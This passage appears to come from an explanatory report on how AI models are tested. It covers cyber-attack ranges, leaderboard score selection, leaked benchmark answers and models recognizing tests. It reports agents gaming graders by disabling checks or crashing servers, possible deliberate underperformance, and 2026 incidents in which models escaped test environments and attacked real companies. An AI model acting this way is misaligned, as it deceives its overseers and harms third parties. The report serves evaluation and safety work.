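| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded 4.5 times as often as the older model on easy challenges and about twice as often on medium and hard ones, but it never succeeded on elite ones. The labels don't reliably indicate difficulty, since the older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. A perfect score in December would have surprised anyone who had read only these results in September.

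Both sets of results can be right, because small improvements at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing an attack. If an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will complete the attack in 0.9^32, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete about 72%. Real steps are not independent, and a model can go back and try another route, but the calculation shows how a model that becomes steadily more reliable can go from almost always failing to often succeeding. Testing on a single network gives little warning of this change. Irregular's many separate challenges would show the gain earlier, though they are a weaker test of whether the model can combine its skills to complete an attack.

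Testing on a single network also limits how far the results generalize. By the rule of thumb used for false matches, 12 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate on this network is below about 3/12, or 25%. That is enough to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds there, but not to predict how it would do on another company's network.

### Which sudden changes the tests would catch

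With general-purpose AI, the product itself often changes, whereas masks changed only the pictures given to the software. A new model with much greater abilities makes old test results out of date just as quickly as a distribution shift does, though it is not strictly one.

Existing tests are best at catching such jumps in capability. Both institutes test strong new models, and AISI's ranges clearly showed the jumps of April and December. The institutes have to test widely because AISI has found that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so a company might release a model that is much better at hacking without having tried to build one. Coverage is still uneven. By December AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody could compare them with Anthropic's or Google's models on the same network.

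New tools and settings can have a similar effect without a new model. A language model becomes an agent when somebody connects it to software that lets it run programs, search files and keep working for hours. AISI has found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the field appears to progress. To learn what agents do, the institute has also analyzed 177,000 tools that people have made for them. This is a useful way to notice change, and NIST had nothing like it for travelers' faces in 2020. But a tester still has to run April's model again to learn what it can do with December's tools.

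A company can also change a model without changing its name. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and the newer one finished 6 of 10 attempts while the older finished 3. By itself this is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that no earlier model had completed, so it probably was better. AISI knew it had a new version, but if a company updates a model without telling the testers, they can find out only by repeating old tests on a schedule. Even then, ten runs could miss a change as large as this one.

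Safeguards can also change between testing and release. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had received, so AISI never tested the exact system the public uses on the range.

The tests are worst at tracking changes in who uses a model. In Zero Energy the model worked alone, and AISI did not measure how much it would help a human attacker. Making an expert a little faster is very different from enabling a teenager to do an expert's work, and a test without human participants can't distinguish the two. If OpenAI opened Daybreak to many more customers, the risk could rise sharply with no change in any test score. To detect that, testers would need studies with volunteers, like the DHS rally, or information about how people use the models after release. NIST has begun to collect practices for this kind of post-release monitoring in NIST AI 800-4,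 but that document surveys practices and does not provide a working system.

### The face recognition test as a benchmark for AI testing

NIST's face test has four strengths that government testing of general-purpose AI only partly shares. One is that NIST keeps a fixed copy of each algorithm, which it can test again when conditions change. CAISI and AISI can do the same with open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which they can download and keep for years. A closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, and when the developer replaces it, outsiders may have no way to repeat the test. An agreement with the developer could require it to keep old versions available to the institutes.

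Secret test data is also harder to protect. NIST runs face recognition software on its own machines and does not allow it to contact any server. When a tester uses a closed model on the developer's computers, the tester normally has to send the tasks there and rely on the company's promise not to look at them or train on them, instead of on a physical barrier. AISI's private networks still have an advantage over public benchmarks, whose questions and answers may already be in a model's training data. But keeping a test secret does not prevent a model from recognizing it as a test.

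The face test's greatest strength is that its scores stay comparable over time, which is probably also the hardest feature to copy. NIST can compare an algorithm from 2020 with one from 2017 because both processed similar photographs at the same false match rate. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to that fixed rate is the token budget. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a model with a larger budget can try more things. AISI calculated its February trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. It would almost certainly have failed at the old limit, and the trend would not have reflected an ability that costs $168 to use.

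Testers therefore have to choose between a fixed budget, which keeps scores comparable, and a realistic one, which keeps them valid. NIST faced a mild version of this choice in 2020, when it gave algorithms an extra half second to process each image. The obvious solution is to report scores at both budgets. AISI came close to this with The Last Ones, publishing the average number of steps completed at every budget up to 100 million tokens, so readers can compare models at whichever budget seems right. But the number of runs varied. Three of the older models had 15 runs each at up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that.

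Error estimates matter a great deal with so few runs. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's chart of completed steps shows each model's lowest and highest results, which helps but doesn't estimate the error in the average. AISI has also released a free tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. Long attacks will still be expensive to repeat. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost, 100 runs on Zero Energy would take about $43,000 and 4,300 hours of running time, which is feasible for a government that can do many runs at once.

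Neither field has good records from real use. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. That was before the December result, and victims often discover a break-in late or keep it quiet, so the lack of an observed rise is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger. Without waiting for better evidence, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, that AI's progress had changed the risk calculation for every organization.

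## Gaming and test recognition in general-purpose AI

If a face recognition algorithm games a test, somebody at the company made it do so, as Volkswagen's engineers did with their diesel cars. NIST wrote the rules for its Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) with only the developer in mind. A general-purpose model can also find ways to score well that nobody planned. It may search the internet for the answers during a test, or write in its reasoning that somebody is probably testing it. Testers therefore have to check both what the developer did before the test and what the model did during it.

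### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score on a scale like that of chess ratings, where the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of votes, and one with a lead of 17 points about 52%.

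In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that a few large companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No academic laboratory tested any privately in that period.

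Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models to see how much a second try could help. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much error, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. This noise does little harm if a developer has to publish every score, but it biases results upward if the developer can pick the highest. The table shows how far the highest score among several identical versions would exceed their true score, on average, with a standard error of 11 points.

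| Versions tested | Average gain from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the effect was much smaller than the paper suggested, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That is plausible, because with 3,000 votes the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical versions would gain about 14. Singh and colleagues give less consistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

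Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Versions do differ, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error is 11 points. The top version will score about 37 points above the average, of which about 24 are real and 13 are luck. But those 24 points reflect only what Arena's voters prefer, so a hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records may gain nothing from them.

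Arena said that new votes after release quickly remove the luck from a score. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But if Arena adds those votes to 2,000 earlier ones, half of the luck will remain when the label comes off. Counting only the new votes would remove all of it.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favored a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the system could handle. Even if access was equal, the companies that entered the most versions gained the most. Singh and colleagues recommended banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.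 NIST's limit of one face recognition entry every four months is much stricter, although its test is so large that luck hardly affects the scores.

A developer that tests many versions also collects more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, as one would expect from fitting a test. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, so the experiment does not show how far the model would have risen on the live leaderboard.

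Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matches the one its developer offers to the public. FRVT has the same problem, since vendors may send NIST software that they do not sell.

### Leaked questions and answers

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can score well by reproducing memorized answers, even if its developer never meant to cheat.

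OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how well models can exploit known software flaws. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also built a private test from recently disclosed flaws, because answers to public benchmarks can leak into training data. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. It could not have remembered those from its training data, so at least part of its ability was genuine. The test does not show how much, if at all, leaked answers raised the ExploitBench score.

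Leaks during a test are easier to measure, because a tester can block them and run the test again. NIST describes how the testing company Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When the company blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Testers have no equally simple test for answers that a model learned in training, because they cannot remove those answers from a finished model.

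Writing new questions after the model's training ends avoids both kinds of leak, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores less comparable over time. An easier precaution is to make answers harder to collect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that benchmark designers share written solutions only on request.

### Credit without doing the task

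In late 2025 CAISI searched the records of its past tests for agents that had gained credit without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* divides the cases it found into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits a gap in the automated scoring.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs that gained credit this way (at least) |
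|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Turned off checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to affect a comparison of two models, but 4.8% is high enough. Suppose one model properly solves 40 of 100 tasks, and another properly solves 37 and gets credit for five more by crashing servers. The weaker model would score higher, 42 to 40.

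CAISI found these cases with a tool that uses language models to review transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. It started with reviewer models that flagged too much, such as every internet search, then had people check the results and refine the rules. The models became more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, because they could then flag runs that succeeded in a different way. CAISI also combined the judgments of several reviewer models because any one of them could occasionally be wrong.

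CAISI's instructions were partly at fault. They didn't tell agents that they couldn't look up answers on Cybench, or that they had to use the named flaw on CVE-Bench. CAISI counts a shortcut as cheating even if the agent had no reason to think it was forbidden, because the score is misleading either way. It has since added the missing rules, cut coding tests off from the internet and limited internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites.

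Britain's AISI found shortcuts far more common, but it counted attempts instead of successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at 14.1%. AISI also used a language model to read the transcripts, and it treats its rates as minimums because this monitor may miss cases. Staff review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a capability result, and as far as AISI knows, no model has received credit for undetected cheating in those results.

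Asking the models what they had done was an unreliable check. Their answers did not consistently disclose the shortcut, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. A tester therefore needs a record of the agent's actions. A government institute can keep one if it runs the test itself, but may not get one from a company that sends only a score.

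It is unclear whether stronger models take more shortcuts. NIST describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any passing score was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often. AISI saw no clear trend with ability and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. Five models are too few to settle the question, and a model may behave differently when a task has no honest solution.

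Testers also have to decide how to score a run in which the model used a shortcut. Counting it as a success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. If a model solves 50 tasks in 100 as intended and 10 by shortcuts, a tester can report both 50 and 60. A better solution, though slower, is to close the loophole and run those 10 tasks again. According to AISI, shortcuts significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organization.

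### Models that follow the grader

Shortcuts may come from something more general that models learn in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model could learn to do what the developer wants or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

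*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, describes a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained the first copy further on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. If a model ignored what the grader rewards, its first copy would not break the promise more often than its second.

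| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Each figure is based on about 300 trials, so chance cannot explain a change that large. The later version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents, so it had probably already learned to expect rewards for finishing.

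The researchers saw a similar trend in 14 coding tests, though its strength varied more from test to test. The documents in these tests concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions followed the grader more, while their preference between users and developers changed comparatively little. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product that OpenAI sold, and o3 was an old model by 2026. The study is stronger evidence of which way this kind of training can push a model than of how far today's models have gone.

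When a government tests a model's ability, a model that tries hard to please the tester causes little trouble, because the tester wants to see its best effort. But in a test of whether the model obeys rules or tells the truth, a good result could mean that the model will behave well in general, or only that it suspected a test and worked out what the tester wanted.

### How testers measure test recognition

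Test recognition, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested.

Researchers usually measure test recognition by counting how often a model mentions it in its written reasoning. According to Forkast, Apollo Research used this method and found signs of recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related measure called verbalized metagaming, which covers any written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

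OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The new model scored about the same as the old one on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Mowshowitz concludes that later Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course. The finding does not establish this, because a model could show more signs of recognizing tests than before and still fail to recognize many of them.

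These counts are probably too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Counts from different models are also hard to compare, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning will seem to recognize fewer tests, even if it recognizes just as many.

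Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing what a model believes and watching whether its behavior changes. This was one reason Højmark and colleagues used invented training documents. If they had told the model directly what the grader wanted, it might have recognized the statement as a test.

### What recognition does to a test result

Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognizes a test and at rate b when it does not. The tester will observe:

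r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a model rarely mistakes real work for a test, it will show the behavior being tested for about as often in use as it does when it believes the work is real. A tester who observes a low rate can't tell whether the model rarely behaves this way when it believes the work is real, or whether it often recognizes tests and avoids the behavior in them.

The clearest example is a test with no failures. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false matches, 300 runs without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. But if the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, only the runs in which it doesn't recognize the test provide evidence about b.

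| Share of tests recognized | Informative runs out of 300 | Highest plausible failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 41% | 177 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | No useful limit |

A model may recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so when the measured rate is 41%, as in Apollo's result, the true share could be anywhere from 41% to nearly 100%. If it were 41%, the problem would be modest, and testers could solve it with more runs. Extra runs do not help if the model recognizes nearly all of them. Even the tests that a model fails to recognize may differ from real work in other ways.

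After its models broke out of a test, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The newer model may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognizing such tests. Transformer reports that Apollo said of its own tests of the model that, given the higher rates of recognition, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model’s alignment or misalignment". OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

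Tests of ability are less vulnerable, at least when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have taken over AISI's simulated company network just by knowing that it was a test. Low scores are harder to trust, because a model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform. OpenAI wrote of GPT-6 Astra that if it tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", according to Transformer. When GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biology tests, Mowshowitz worried that this might be deliberate. A small drop can also happen by chance, and nobody has shown that the model underperformed on purpose.

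However, recognizing a test need not change a model's behavior. In the formula, if a and b are equal, the observed rate equals b whatever the value of r. A model that keeps its promises because it has learned to keep promises would do so both in a test and outside one. A high rate of recognition is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but does not by itself show that the result is wrong. To find out whether it is, a tester has to compare a with b, which means finding out how the same model acts when it takes its surroundings to be real. A series of accidents in 2026 provided some evidence on this.

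### Real systems treated as simulations

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that the first search had missed. On September 9, it reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

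In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, which had supplied the test environments. The tests were capture-the-flag puzzles with fictional targets, and nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

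- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company's system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
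- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

The usual worry about test recognition is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Here, models made the opposite error and did harm in the real world while their written reasoning mostly described a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that its environment must be staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

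In July Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points in the middle of the run. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

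This partly supports the reply that recognition need not change behavior. Mythos 5 behaved similarly across a wide range of evidence about whether its surroundings were simulated or real, so a simulated test could have predicted what it did. But unambiguous evidence did change its behavior, and other models responded to different things. Opus 4.7 attacked less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model stopped in the original run but continued in most of the reruns. A tester who finds that a and b are close for one model cannot assume they are equal for another.

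The same doubt applies to newer models. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the 30% rate to the real world. The rate might be lower there if the models recognized that the systems were real, but Mythos 5 had said the real internet was simulated.

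### Realism and isolation

Making a test more realistic helps prevent an agent from recognizing it, but also makes the agent more likely to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Hacking tests often include convincing company names, websites and login pages. An agent that has worked through hundreds of these tests has some reason to treat the next convincing company as part of another test. Testers therefore can't rely on the agent to notice when it has left the test. The more realistic the test, the more they need a barrier that keeps the agent out of real systems regardless of what it concludes.

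In the 2026 incidents, that barrier was missing or failed for three different reasons. Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open by mistake. OpenAI's models got through a barrier by exploiting an unknown flaw. AISI chose not to have a barrier, giving its agents open internet access to find out what they could do under permissive conditions. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test, and its *Incident Report* describes agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and keeps the case separate from Anthropic's own incidents because AISI had allowed internet access deliberately.

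Internet access makes some tests more valid, since a real attacker would have it. CAISI's list of approved websites is a compromise that lets an agent install ordinary software but not reach strangers' computers. A tester could also copy the parts of the internet that a task needs onto a closed network. Either arrangement may lower a model's score somewhat, but that is a small loss compared with the risk of attacking a company that never agreed to take part, and the tester can report the limit with the result.

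Checking the barrier before a test would have prevented Anthropic's incidents with less effort than changing the models. Anthropic listed other measures that might have helped, including live monitoring and clear instructions about which systems were in scope. Clear instructions also make the result easier to interpret. If a model attacks an outside company after being told not to, the tester learns something about the model, whereas the same attack under vague instructions could be a misunderstanding.

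Anthropic's pre-release testing now includes a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution and gives mixed signs of whether it is a simulation. The company had never given its models such an exercise before. Testers can go further by running the same task several times on a closed network, with strong evidence of a simulation in some runs and strong evidence of real systems in others. A large difference in behavior between the two sets of runs would show that ordinary test results are a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. A small difference would be reassuring, but only if the model had found the evidence of real systems convincing.
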